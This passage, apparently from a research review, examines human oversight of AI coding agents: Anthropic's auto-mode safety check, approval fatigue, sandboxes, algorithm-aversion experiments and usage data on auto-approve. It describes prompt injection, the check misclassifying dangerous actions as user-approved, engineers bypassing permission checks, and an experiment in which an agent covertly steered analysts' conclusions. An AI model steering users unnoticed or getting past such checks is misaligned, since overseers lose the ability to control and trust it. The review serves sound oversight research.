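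The evidence for lasting damage is weaker than the evidence for fatigue. The paper draws on studies of earlier automation, a review of students who rely on AI chatbots, early measurements of brain activity in people writing essays with AI, and developers' own accounts of losing concentration. Together these make a loss of skill plausible, but a study that followed agent users for a year and tested whether they caught fewer errors at the end would be much more convincing.

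Many of the remedies deliberately slow the work. A user might have to write down their own recommendation before seeing the agent's. This is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. At a high-stakes moment, the screen might show the question "What assumption does this approval rest on?" The agent might also offer several courses of action, because choosing among them takes more thought than pressing yes.

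Mitchell and colleagues don't want this friction everywhere. They treat expert attention as scarce and would let agents do many things without approval. An agent could complete a whole unit of work and then show all the related changes at once, so the reviewer can see how they fit together. This would help people regain what researchers call situation awareness, an understanding of what is happening and what it means. A developer who returns after an hour needs to know what the agent was trying to do, what it has already changed and what it plans next, and a prompt to approve a single command provides very little of that.

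Other proposals are for employers. Staff would regularly do the underlying task without AI, so that someone in the organisation could still tell good work from bad. They would learn what kinds of mistakes agents make and how to notice when their own attention is fading. Employers would enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks and divide long jobs into shifts. They would avoid giving oversight to anyone who benefits from approving the output, and drop productivity targets that reward quick approval.

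An employer could test its reviewers with planted errors and give those who miss one a break or more training. It could also look for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a manager could use the data to rate employees. Reviewers would then have a reason to spend longer on each screen, whether or not they were reading it.

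Users may not like these designs. The paper mentions early evidence that people prefer systems that do less to curb their over-reliance. Customers' wish for control may therefore not produce good oversight. For example, a customer may ask for an approval button but resent having to explain why they pressed it.

### Where the two approaches conflict

The views of Anthropic and of Mitchell and colleagues overlap. Mitchell and colleagues' list includes limits within which an agent can act freely, as well as automated checks before a person reviews the work. But they want software to verify only things that "do not require judgement". A program can confirm that a payment is below $500 or that a file is in the right folder. Auto mode's check requires judgement because it has to interpret what the user meant, and Anthropic's own account shows how hard this is. In most of the failures Anthropic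 examined, the check had detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up" some work, for instance, doesn't mean the user has agreed to overwrite its history.

Mitchell and colleagues' argument also raises a problem with the return to manual approval. Suppose an agent has spent three hours moving a shop's customer records to a new database while the developer was in meetings. The check blocks three actions in a row, and the developer comes back to a prompt to approve a single command. They now take over at the session's most difficult point, knowing less about it than at any time since it began. They could read through the record before answering, but pressing yes is quicker and also restarts auto mode.

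Anthropic has a good reply, which is that its old system relied on a developer who had already answered perhaps two hundred prompts that afternoon. In its tests, people became worse at spotting dangerous commands as a session went on, while the check did not. Anthropic could also adopt a better handover screen without giving up the check. In one respect, auto mode already resembles what Mitchell and colleagues recommend. A user who wants to clear a block by telling the agent to go ahead must name the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, and the permission usually covers one action.

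The objection about lost skill is harder for Anthropic to answer. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes by hand, but this works only if they can still do it well. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, a developer who has let software approve all routine actions for a year will be worse at reviewing, and nothing in auto mode would reveal the decline. Manual prompts don't solve this either, since approving a hundred of them a day is poor practice for judging a database change. Practice without the agent might help, but employers would have to provide it.

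Employers may not want to pay for enforced breaks and days without AI. Anthropic says that auto mode users at Team and Enterprise customers that adopted it submit about 25% more code changes. The people who chose auto mode may have been more productive anyway, so it may account for only part of the difference. Even a much smaller gain would make these measures look expensive, which is the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Friction can also backfire. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely.

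Both approaches rely on people to make the important choices themselves, but an experiment by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* casts doubt on how independently they do so. The researchers asked 50 professional analysts to study a dataset with a coding agent and recommend a policy. At four points in the analysis there were two defensible options, and a coin flip decided which one the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their explanations.

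An automated action check could not have helped here, because nothing the agent did was dangerous. The result seems to favour Mitchell and colleagues, who would have had the analysts write down their own choices first. But the agent's preference also made analysts 53 percentage points more likely to abandon a side they had already taken, so writing down a choice may not protect it for long against an agent that argues well. It would at least show that the person had changed their mind, which the analysts' own accounts often did not. Because both options were reasonable, the experiment measured the agent's influence and can't show that the analysts made worse decisions.

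### Limiting what an agent can reach

Both remedies depend on someone or something judging the agent's actions correctly. The programmer Simon Willison would rather rely less on that judgement. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he accepts that constant approval fails and that auto mode is better, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results. He is also looking for practical ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

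Willison's greatest concern is prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that an agent reads. Anthropic has a separate program that scans such material and warns the agent about anything suspicious. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Willison (2026) had already explained in March that he distrusts defences built on AI because they are non-deterministic, meaning they may not give the same answer every time. He prefers a sandbox, an enclosed environment with fixed limits on which files a program can open and which computers it can contact. If the sandbox blocks access to a customer database, for example, the agent can't delete the database even if it badly misunderstands its task.

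In November, Willison and the research lab Prime Radiant released three working versions of what Willison (2026) calls an external sandbox. The agent stays outside the sandbox and sends code to run inside it. The owner can list the internet addresses the code may contact. The sandbox can also supply passwords to outside services, so the agent never has them.

This is the "least privilege" that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and it avoids much of what Mitchell and colleagues complain about. The owner sets the limits once, before the work starts, and they don't loosen over a long day. But knowing what access a job requires still takes skill. Owners who grant too little will find that the agent can't finish, and may respond by giving it access to everything.

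Anthropic agrees that sandboxes are safe but objects to the upkeep. Every new capability needs configuring, and any task that requires the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. That is a reason to combine a sandbox with the check, which Claude Code allows. The sandbox can prevent the worst outcomes, and the check can deal with the actions the sandbox still permits.

How much danger a sandbox can remove depends on the agent's job. An agent that writes a program from scratch needs little beyond an empty folder, so a sandbox can remove most of the danger. An agent that maintains the customer database must be able to change customer records, and restricting its access can't prevent mistaken deletions without also preventing correct ones. An email assistant is even harder to confine, because its purpose is to read private messages and send new ones, which are also the main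 ways it could do harm. For jobs like these, someone or something still has to judge the agent's proposed actions.

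## Does being able to intervene make people use automation?

Companies that make AI agents hope that letting users judge an agent's actions will prevent harm and attract customers. Much of the evidence that control makes people more willing to use automation comes from forecasting experiments, in which participants were paid for accurate predictions and chose whether to rely on a statistical model. None of these experiments involved an agent, but the researchers randomly chose which participants could change the model's forecasts. This let them isolate the effect of being able to intervene, which isn't possible with surveys or sales figures.

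### Turning down a better forecaster

Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to use an algorithm even when it outperforms humans, especially after they have seen it make mistakes. The term comes from Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016) describes their earlier experiments, in which people had to rely either entirely on an algorithm's forecasts or entirely on their own. Most people who knew nothing about the algorithm's record chose the algorithm. Those who had watched it make mistakes were much more likely to choose the human forecasts, even when they had also seen the algorithm do better.

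According to Dietvorst and colleagues, people tend to think algorithms are better than humans at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently, but worse at learning from mistakes and spotting exceptions to a rule. These beliefs may explain why someone who accepts that an algorithm is better on average would still want to step in when it looks wrong.

Algorithm aversion is common but not universal. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with people at the West Point military academy on a test of identifying aircraft. Both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, more often than they showed automation bias (accepting an automated system's output even when it is wrong). But Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked people to evaluate answers to economic questions and found no sign that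 they favoured those written by humans.

Letting people intervene would not remove every reason for algorithm aversion. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe list a desire for agency among its causes, along with a moral or emotional dislike of being judged by algorithms and a belief that some human experts know things algorithms don't. For example, a patient who thinks a doctor knows more than any program gains little from being allowed to edit the program's diagnosis.

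### How much control people needed

To test the effect of control, Dietvorst and colleagues had 288 people at a university laboratory predict how real high-school students had ranked on a standardised maths test. Each participant judged 20 students, using nine facts about each. The researchers also told participants about a statistical model that used the same nine facts and drew on data from thousands of students. They said its predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

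Participants received $10 for an hour of experiments, including this 20-minute task, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The bonus was $5 if their official forecasts were within 5 percentiles of the truth on average, and fell by $1 for each additional 5 percentiles of error.

Before starting, most participants had to decide whether to stake this bonus on the model's forecasts or their own. Only 32% of those who could not change the model's forecasts chose the model, compared with 76% of those who could move every forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% of those who could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts with any number they liked. The remaining participants did not face this choice, but saw the model's forecast for each student and could use it as much or as little as they wanted.

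Dietvorst and colleagues then tested how little control would be enough. They gave the same task to 816 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, for $1 and a bonus of up to 50 cents. Among people who could not change the model's forecasts, 47% chose to use it. The share was 71% among those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5, and 68% with a limit of 2. The differences between the three limits could easily be due to chance.

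A limit of two percentiles gives people very little actual control over a model that misses by an average of 17.5. Moving every forecast two percentiles in the right direction would at best have reduced the average error to 15.5, and the bonus would have been 20 cents either way. People who chose the model didn't use all the control they had, moving its forecasts by an average of 5 percentiles when the limit was 10, 2.6 when it was 5, and 1.3 when it was 2.

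Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome, but not necessarily more of it. They note that they did not test limits below 2 percentiles or above 10, so a limit of 1 might have put people off and a limit of 20 might have attracted more people. They measured people's choices, satisfaction and confidence, but not how much control people felt they had. The experiments therefore show that offering control increases use, but not that feeling in control is the reason.

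People seem more willing to commit to any imperfect adviser, human or machine, if they can amend the advice. In another experiment, some participants could use an algorithm's forecasts and others could use a person's, and the researchers described both sources as off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Being able to adjust each forecast by up to 5 percentiles raised use of the algorithm's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and use of the person's from 21% to 41%. A study by Schaap and colleagues, which AIhub summarised in *Benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision making* (2023), similarly found that in concrete situations, people cared more about what they stood to gain and how much control they had than about whether a machine made the decision.

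### What control did to accuracy

In both experiments on test scores, people who could adjust the model made smaller errors and earned more than those who could not. They did better because more of them used the model, which was better at the task than they were. There is no sign that they were good at correcting its mistakes.

A further experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues makes this clearer, because its 818 online participants had no choice of method in the first round. The researchers required some to use the model's forecasts unchanged, let others adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and let the rest change them freely. People who could change the forecasts freely did significantly worse than those who had to accept them, while people with the 10-percentile limit did about as well as the model alone.

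Giving people more freedom to change a model's forecasts could even cancel the benefit of getting them to use it. In an experiment that Dietvorst and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the paper, 1,040 people estimated how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. The model's estimates were off by an average of 4.3 places. Among people who could not change the model's forecasts, 47% chose to use it. The share was 75% among those who could move each forecast by up to five places, and 77% among those who could change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount.

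The people with ten unlimited changes were no more accurate than those who could change nothing, even though far more of them used the model. Those who used it often made large changes. They moved the forecasts they could alter by an average of 4.2 places, compared with 1.8 under the five-place limit. Those who rejected the model also forecast unusually badly, perhaps because they were careless. A company that compared the two adjustable versions only by how many people chose them would have had no reason to prefer the five-place version, which produced better forecasts.

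Sele and Chugunova (2024) also found, in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, that keeping a person involved made people more willing to use automated decisions but made the decisions less accurate.

### Giving control back

People who had been allowed to adjust the model were later more willing to use it without adjustments. After the first ten forecasts in the experiment with 818 people, Dietvorst and colleagues told participants how far off they had been and let them choose a method for ten more. Of those who had been able to change the model's forecasts, 30% chose to use the model alone, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to accept its forecasts.

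One explanation is that control makes people like an algorithm more. People who had to accept the algorithm's forecasts were less satisfied from the start, and their satisfaction fell after they learned their results, which were at least as good as everyone else's. But they had made no forecasts of their own, so they had not found out how hard the task was. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that this may have left these participants with too much faith in their own judgement.

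In *Wharton's Cade Massey and Joseph Simmons discuss how to overcome 'algorithm aversion'*, an interview with the business school's own publication, the two researchers describe something similar outside the laboratory, at schools that could change a model's output as much as they wanted. The schools were sceptical at first and relied on the model only partly, but over time they came to use its output almost unaltered. This is a good result if the model is better than the staff, but staff who have stopped changing the output may also have stopped looking for mistakes.

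### Repeating the experiments

Later researchers have mostly confirmed that adjustability increases use, though their results are more mixed than the original experiments suggest. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in a paper also called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, compared outcome control, which lets people influence how a model's predictions affect the final decision (by adjusting them, for example), with process control, which lets people influence how the model is built. To test process control, they let some participants choose the type of algorithm used to train the model and let others change the information it used.

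Their results partly confirmed the earlier finding about outcome control. Letting people choose the training algorithm also reduced their aversion, but letting them change the model's inputs did not. This is a little surprising, since an ordinary person probably has a better idea of which facts matter than of which training algorithm to use. Offering outcome and process control together reduced aversion no more than offering one of them, which fits the finding that a small amount of control produces most of the effect. In a workshop paper on the same research, *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), Cheng and Chouldechova also discuss how hard it is to replicate such studies with online workers. They had recruited people through two online services, Mechanical Turk and Prolific.

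Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, had 280 people on Prolific predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, the time of day and the type of day. Demand averaged 190 bicycles an hour, and the model's predictions were off by about 80. Participants could earn up to £5 for accuracy. The model was chosen by 51.1% of those who could not change its predictions and 73.9% of those who could adjust each one by up to 50 bicycles.

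Bohlen and colleagues also tested whether people would want less control if they understood the model better. Half the participants saw charts of how each factor, such as temperature, affected the predictions. Of those who saw the charts, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who saw the charts also made slightly smaller errors, but the researchers calculated that reliably detecting such a small effect would have required 1,289 participants. The charts may have had little effect because people saw them only once, before they knew they would have to choose.

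This matters because good oversight requires knowledge as well as the ability to intervene. If customers respond to a control but not to an explanation that would help them use it well, a maker gains more customers by adding the control than by adding the explanation.

Some of Bohlen and colleagues' participants improved on a good model when they saw its predictions first, though most did not. Average error was 128 bicycles for people who could not change the model's predictions, 110 for those who could change them by up to 50, and 100 for those who could change them freely. Everyone in the last group saw the predictions, while people in the other groups who rejected the model had to forecast without them. Of all 280 participants, 68 beat the model, and 67 of those had access to its predictions.

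*Interaction Context is Key* combined 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion. On average, the methods tested had a fairly small effect of 0.23 standard deviations. Changing how people interact with the algorithm had the largest effect, at 0.55 standard deviations. This category includes more than adjustability, but the result supports the view that what people can do with an algorithm matters more than what they are told about it.

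### Paying to decide

The forecasting experiments can't easily show whether people chose the adjustable model to improve its forecasts or simply to have a say. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) separated these motives in *The Control Premium*, using an experiment without automation.

Participants in one study could win money by betting that either they or a partner would answer a quiz question correctly. The researchers separately asked them how likely each person was to be right. Given those beliefs, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they had cared only about money. They actually did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of their expected earnings to keep control.

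Overconfidence can't explain the difference, because the comparison uses people's own estimates, which would already reflect any overconfidence about knowing the answer. The result suggests that people value control for its own sake, at least when the alternative is to depend on another person. But the premium is modest. It might determine which of two similar products someone chooses, but it probably wouldn't lead many people to do a day's work themselves if an agent could do it well for a few dollars.

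### Whether the control has to be real

People who can adjust a forecast by two percentiles have a little real control over it. A control that has no effect is a stricter test of whether people respond to the mere appearance of control.

The psychologist Ellen Langer made the idea famous in *The Illusion of Control* (1975). In one experiment, office workers bought $1 lottery tickets showing football players. Some chose their ticket and others received one. When Langer's team later asked how much they would sell their ticket for, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average, and the others wanted $1.96. Choosing a ticket can't improve its chances of winning, so many psychologists concluded that choosing gives people a false sense of control.

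Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, expected to confirm that it does but ended up rejecting the idea. They point out that people might ask a higher price for a ticket they chose without believing it is more likely to win, because they like the player on it or would feel worse if they sold it and it won.

In 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, people who chose their own lottery numbers were usually no more confident of winning than people who received random numbers, and they usually bet no more. In one experiment that compared real and illusory control, people who chose their number bet more only when the choice could improve their odds. Participants had 50 cents to bet on a number from 1 to 6, and a win would triple their bet. When every number had a 35% chance of winning, people bet 18 cents on average whether or not they had chosen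 the number. When the chances ran from 10% for the number 1 to 60% for the number 6, people bet 25 cents on average if they could choose and 20 cents if they could not.

In a few of the experiments, people who chose did give themselves better odds. With three boxes, one of which held a prize, they put their chances at 35.6% on average, compared with 32.1% for people given a box at random. Klusowski and colleagues suspected that some people already had a favourite box. If a few people think the middle box is lucky, all of them will take it when they can choose, but only about a third of them will get it when a computer assigns the boxes. The choosers will then be more confident on average, even though choosing has not changed how likely anyone thinks each box is to win.

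To check, the researchers asked some people to estimate the odds before anyone had a box. Between a quarter and a third gave the boxes unequal chances, despite having just read that the chances were equal. People's estimates for the box they thought most likely to win were no higher after they had chosen. People also did not always want a meaningless choice. When 152 laboratory participants could either pick one of several identical-looking chocolates or have one picked at random, 69% chose the random pick.

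These results count against the idea that people value any choice, even a meaningless one. But the participants could see that the options were equivalent, and a company that sells a product with a useless control is unlikely to say so. Social media settings are a closer comparison, because users can rarely tell what a setting has done.

In *The illusion of control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues built a feed of posts with controls for deciding what it showed. For some people, the controls worked at random. Viewers were more satisfied with the feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed did not show what they expected, they often blamed themselves, even if the controls were fake. If users of AI agents also blame themselves, developers may hear few complaints about a control that does nothing.

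The effect was much weaker in a later test. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), again including Vaccaro, had 762 Americans browse a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Some participants had a slider that selected posts by popularity, some had a slider that selected them at random, and others had no slider. In the original experiment, a fake slider had raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. This time, the largest difference between any two groups was about 0.13 points, between people with the working slider and people with a randomly ordered feed and no slider.

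The difference was small partly because fewer than a third of the people who had a slider touched it. Those who used the fake one were slightly more likely to feel in control (12%, compared with 8%), and this was associated with slightly greater satisfaction. The working slider had a similar effect. Hsu and colleagues also gave some people a button that only swapped the first two threads in the feed, to test whether clicking was pleasant in itself. The button had no noticeable benefit. They think the best explanation is that people expected the slider to improve the feed and judged the feed accordingly.

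Hsu and colleagues repeated the test with 123 people who used their own Twitter feeds, and again found little difference in satisfaction. They suggest that the original fake slider may have been useful by accident. The earlier feed showed only ten posts at a time, so moving the slider let people see more. In the newer version, people could keep scrolling.

The lottery and feed experiments suggest that people respond to the control they think they have, and that they judge it fairly well when they can see the evidence. People ignored a choice that plainly made no difference. When they could not check whether a control worked, a fake one had about the same effect as a real one, and both effects were small. Makers therefore have less to gain from fake controls than the 2018 study implied, and little to gain from a working control that customers can't tell from a fake. Both conclusions are tentative,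 because the feed experiments measured satisfaction after a minute of browsing and did not ask anyone to adopt a product.

### When control leads people to take more risk

Control may also affect how much people entrust to a system once they are using it. Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein tested this with personal information in *Misplaced Confidences* (2013). In one experiment, students answered questions for a profile on a new campus website. Some were told that the site would publish every profile, and others that it would publish a random half. The second group revealed less, although other people were only half as likely to see their answers. They seem to have reacted more to losing control over publication than to the risk of others seeing their answers.

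In another experiment, which Hsu and colleagues summarise, the researchers varied how much control people had over the publication of their answers to sensitive questions. People with more explicit control disclosed more. But controlling publication does not give people control over what readers do with the information afterwards. A privacy control can therefore leave people more exposed, even if it works exactly as described.

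The danger is greater if the control does less than users think. Hsu and colleagues describe a Facebook setting that let people restrict their information to "Friends Only", but Facebook still shared it with outside apps those friends used. A lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement followed. Many users had presumably posted things they would have kept private if they had known.

An agent could produce the same pattern. A person who would not normally let software read their email might do so because the agent has to ask before sending anything. That requirement limits what the agent can send, but not what it can read or pass on in other ways. Whether the person is safer overall depends on how much the approval prompt reduces the risk and how much extra access they grant because of it. The privacy experiments show that the second effect can be large enough to matter, but not how large it is for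 agents.

### From forecasts to agents

A little control makes people more willing to start using automation, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to AI agents. It held for predictions of test scores, airline passengers and bicycle rentals, and for human advice as well as algorithms. The increases were large, usually more than 20 percentage points. People deciding whether to try an agent face a similar choice between relying on an imperfect system and doing the work themselves.

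Agent users may care more than the forecasters did about how much control they have. The forecasters lost nothing by accepting a narrow limit, because the model was better than they were and the limit kept their forecasts close to the model's. Someone choosing between an agent that stops at once and one that finishes its current task first has much more at stake, but the experiments give no reason to assume that higher stakes would make people pay closer attention to the difference.

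A single mistake by an agent can also do far more harm than a single bad forecast. A forecast that is 30 percentiles off costs the forecaster a few cents, and good forecasts elsewhere make up for it. But 500 useful actions don't make up for deleting the only copy of a customer database. An overseer therefore needs to leave most of an agent's actions alone and completely overturn the rare disastrous one. A limit of two percentiles rules out such a large correction. Ten unlimited changes allow it, but in the airline experiment, people who could make ten changes were no more accurate than those who could make none.

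People may do better when they know things the model doesn't. The forecasters had almost no such information. Dietvorst and colleagues contrast them with experts at supply-chain companies, who often had it. In a 2009 study by Fildes and colleagues, those experts' large adjustments made forecasts more accurate, while their small ones were unnecessary. Similarly, a developer might know that last night's backup failed when an agent proposes to delete old files. Limiting that developer to small corrections would remove the most valuable part of their control.

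Intervening also takes more effort with an agent. Participants who chose the adjustable model still had to enter all 20 forecasts, so changing one took almost no extra effort. When people interrupt an agent, they take back some of the work it was meant to save them. They may therefore choose an agent because they can supervise it, then supervise it less than they expected. Most of the experiments could not detect this because people chose only once, before they began, and even the one that let them choose again did so after only ten forecasts. Surveys and usage records covering months of work with agents are better evidence on whether people still want control over time.

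Finally, the researchers told the forecasters how accurate the model was. People who adopt an agent rarely have a comparable figure, and they know even less about how well its controls work. They could test the stop control on a harmless task, as a careful firm would. But if just having the control reassures them, they have little reason to test it before they need it.

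## Does the wish for control last once automation is familiar?

People trying an agent for the first time have to guess how often they will need to step in. After a few months they have a much better idea. They may then want less control because the agent has rarely needed correcting, or because they are tired of checking it. In surveys, most people still want a part in the work, but usage records show that they hand over more of it as they gain experience, starting with the approval of individual actions.

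### What people say they want

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each person considered nine tasks, each from a different area of life, such as travel, personal finance or mental health. For each task, they said how much they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. They answered "the entire amount" 15.0% of the time, "none" 16.0% of the time, and between "a little" and "a lot" the rest of the time.

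The amount of automation people wanted varied widely by area. They wanted full automation in 25.3% of answers about communication, 21.1% of those about travel and 10.0% of those about mental health. In 31.8% of the mental health answers, they wanted no automation. Opinion was divided on personal finance, which had the third-highest share of "the entire amount" and the second-highest share of "none".

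People can want an AI to do less for reasons other than control. Those who worried that automation would make their lives less fulfilling also wanted less of it, and someone who loves cooking might turn down a recipe agent they would trust completely. Wheeler and colleagues also asked everyone who wanted some automation to describe how the AI should do the task. They conclude that people favour "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work and the person keeps the final say. One respondent, for example, wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. Yet people explicitly asked for review, approval, an override or the final decision in only 8.8% of the usable answers, while they asked the AI to carry out the task itself in 48.0%. Some people who didn't ask for the final say may have taken it for granted.

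People who had already used AI for a task wanted more of that task automated than people who hadn't, by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. This is the difference among people with the same trust rating, so it leaves out any effect that experience has by making people trust AI more. Trust was much more strongly associated with wanting automation, at 0.47 points for each point of trust. The survey can't show that using AI changes what people want, because those who like automation are also the most likely to have tried it.

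People can be uncomfortable using an agent for the first time even when it does the task well. None of the students whom Pochampally and colleagues observed had used an agent like OpenClaw before. They disliked it when the agent acted without first showing them what it would do, even if they rated the result a success. The researchers call this "delegation regret". They observed each student for about 45 minutes, so they can't say whether the regret would fade after the agent had done many tasks well.

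*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) reports another experiment, which found signs of change within a single session. The participants were 56 people at an Italian technical university, most of them studying computer science. They watched seven short videos of everyday activities, answered a question about the order of events and then saw an answer presented as an AI's. They rated their trust from 0 to 4 and said what they would do with a similar video: reject the AI's help, use it but check the output independently, or delegate fully.

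Over the 392 trials, participants chose to check the output 58.7% of the time, rejected help 29.1% of the time and delegated fully 12.2% of the time. Even when they rated their trust at 3 or 4, they kept control in 79.3% of trials, either by rejecting the AI's help or by using it and checking the output (67%). They delegated fully in 42% of the trials they rated 4, the top of the scale, compared with 12% of those they rated 3.

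Participants also became more willing to delegate over time. The odds of choosing a more hands-off option rose by about 22% with each further task, so they were slightly more than three times as high by the seventh task as at the first. Trust did not rise in the same way, and the increase remained after the researchers accounted for trust. Chiatti and colleagues say they can't tell whether participants grew used to the AI or just grew tired, and they treat the result as exploratory. Promising to check also took no effort, since nobody had to do the checking.

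Software developers, who have more experience with agents than most people, also say they supervise them. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports a late-April survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, in which 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot and 60% said they block agents from making unapproved changes to a system. The share using agents at work was 59%, up from 31% in the company's 2025 survey. Fewer respondents strongly agreed that accuracy was a barrier (47%, down from 57%) or that security was (44%, down from 56%).

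The use of agents had nearly doubled in a year, so many of these developers were fairly new to them. The survey therefore doesn't establish that developers lost some of their fear but kept their caution. Stack Overflow also gives no earlier figure for autopilot, so the survey can't show whether individual developers were loosening their supervision.

People still seem to want a human somewhere in the process even when an AI has a good record. *85% Reject an AI Boss* (Meyers, 2026) describes a Quinnipiac University poll that asked 1,397 American adults about a hypothetical medical AI that was better than humans at reading scans. Only 3% wanted the AI alone to read a scan, while 81% wanted an AI and a person together. As patients, they would be relying on someone qualified to supervise the AI for them, which is different from a developer wanting to approve a command personally.

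### What people do as they gain experience

Usage records show more delegation than the surveys suggest. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) compares Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. The product still asked for approval of each action by default, so anyone using auto-approve had chosen it. New users turned on full auto-approve in about 20% of their sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

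Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic counts a turn as the work the agent does from when it starts until it finishes, has a question or the user interrupts it.

Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise. Beginners approve each action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch what it does and step in when something goes wrong. They may also have a better sense of when to step in. If this is right, experienced users have swapped a tedious form of control for one that lets them focus on the moments that need attention.

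The rise in interruptions is weaker support for this than it looks, because users can also stop an action by refusing a prompt, and Anthropic appears to count refusals separately. Suppose a beginner sees three prompts per turn (an invented figure) and refuses 3% of them, the overall rate Anthropic reported in August. The beginner would then refuse at least one action in about 9% of turns, in addition to interrupting 5% of them. An experienced user who had turned off the prompts and interrupted 9% of turns would step in less often than the beginner. Interruptions can therefore rise while people object to fewer of the agent's actions.

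Longer turns also give users more chances to interrupt. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that each prompt set off about five actions when it came from a novice and about twelve when it came from an expert. "Expert" here means someone who knows the subject of the task well but may be new to Claude Code. If turns lengthen in the same proportion as people gain experience with the product, new users, who interrupt 5% of turns, would interrupt once per 100 actions. Experienced users, who interrupt 9% of turns, would do so slightly less often per action, once per 133.

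People may be justified in relaxing their oversight somewhat. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People who step in less because the agent makes fewer mistakes are responding sensibly. But a success rate mostly reflects ordinary work, and it could double without any change in how often the agent does something disastrous.

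Other evidence suggests that people supervise less when supervision is hard, whether or not the work is safe. Anthropic examined individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of actions on very complex ones, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. That is a good reason to supervise complex tasks in some other way, but it doesn't show that they need less supervision.

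The agent may take over some of the decisions about when a person should check its work. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. This can spare users from watching continuously, but it makes their control depend on the agent recognising its own uncertainty, and an agent that has confidently misunderstood its instructions will not ask. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

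### Whether the same people changed

The difference between new and experienced users might mostly reflect who becomes a heavy user, rather than any effect of experience. Anthropic's comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Even the earliest of them had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 by mid-February. Most people don't use any product that much. Those who do may have wanted auto-approve from the start, while people who disliked giving up control may have used the agent less or stopped using it.

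Anthropic describes the increase in auto-approve as gradual and interprets it as a steady accumulation of trust. Auto-approve would also increase gradually if cautious users dropped out a few at a time. A study could settle the question by following the same people from their first session and reporting separately on those who left. If the remaining users had the same habits in their first week as in their twentieth, experience would not be the cause of the increase.

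Product-wide figures are harder to interpret when many new users arrive quickly. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. The longest turns (99.9th percentile) had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January, but then became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests that the new users and a return from holiday projects to more limited work tasks both contributed. Existing users could therefore have been giving the agent more freedom even as the overall figure fell.

 

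Selection probably accounts for some of the rise in auto-approve, because the heaviest users are an unusual group. People also seem to relax. In the Italian experiment, participants delegated more even though their stated trust stayed the same. People who know their subject may plausibly be aiming their supervision better. In sessions that ran into trouble, experts reached a verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%, and novices were much more likely to give up. But Anthropic measured whether people got what they wanted, and a developer can get a working program without noticing that the agent copied a password into it.

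### Permissions that outlast the decision

A person can also give up control once and forget about it. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written at least one standing rule that let typed commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% had a rule allowing any command, and another 43% had one allowing any program in a language such as Python. It doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who had written a rule, so the share of users with very broad rules could be as low as 24% or as high as 48%.

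At some point, 62% of users had either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a typed command. This figure combines decisions that give up very different amounts of control, from letting the agent run the test suite without asking to turning off every check. The quarter of sessions that began with the checks off is a clearer sign that many people no longer wanted prompts.

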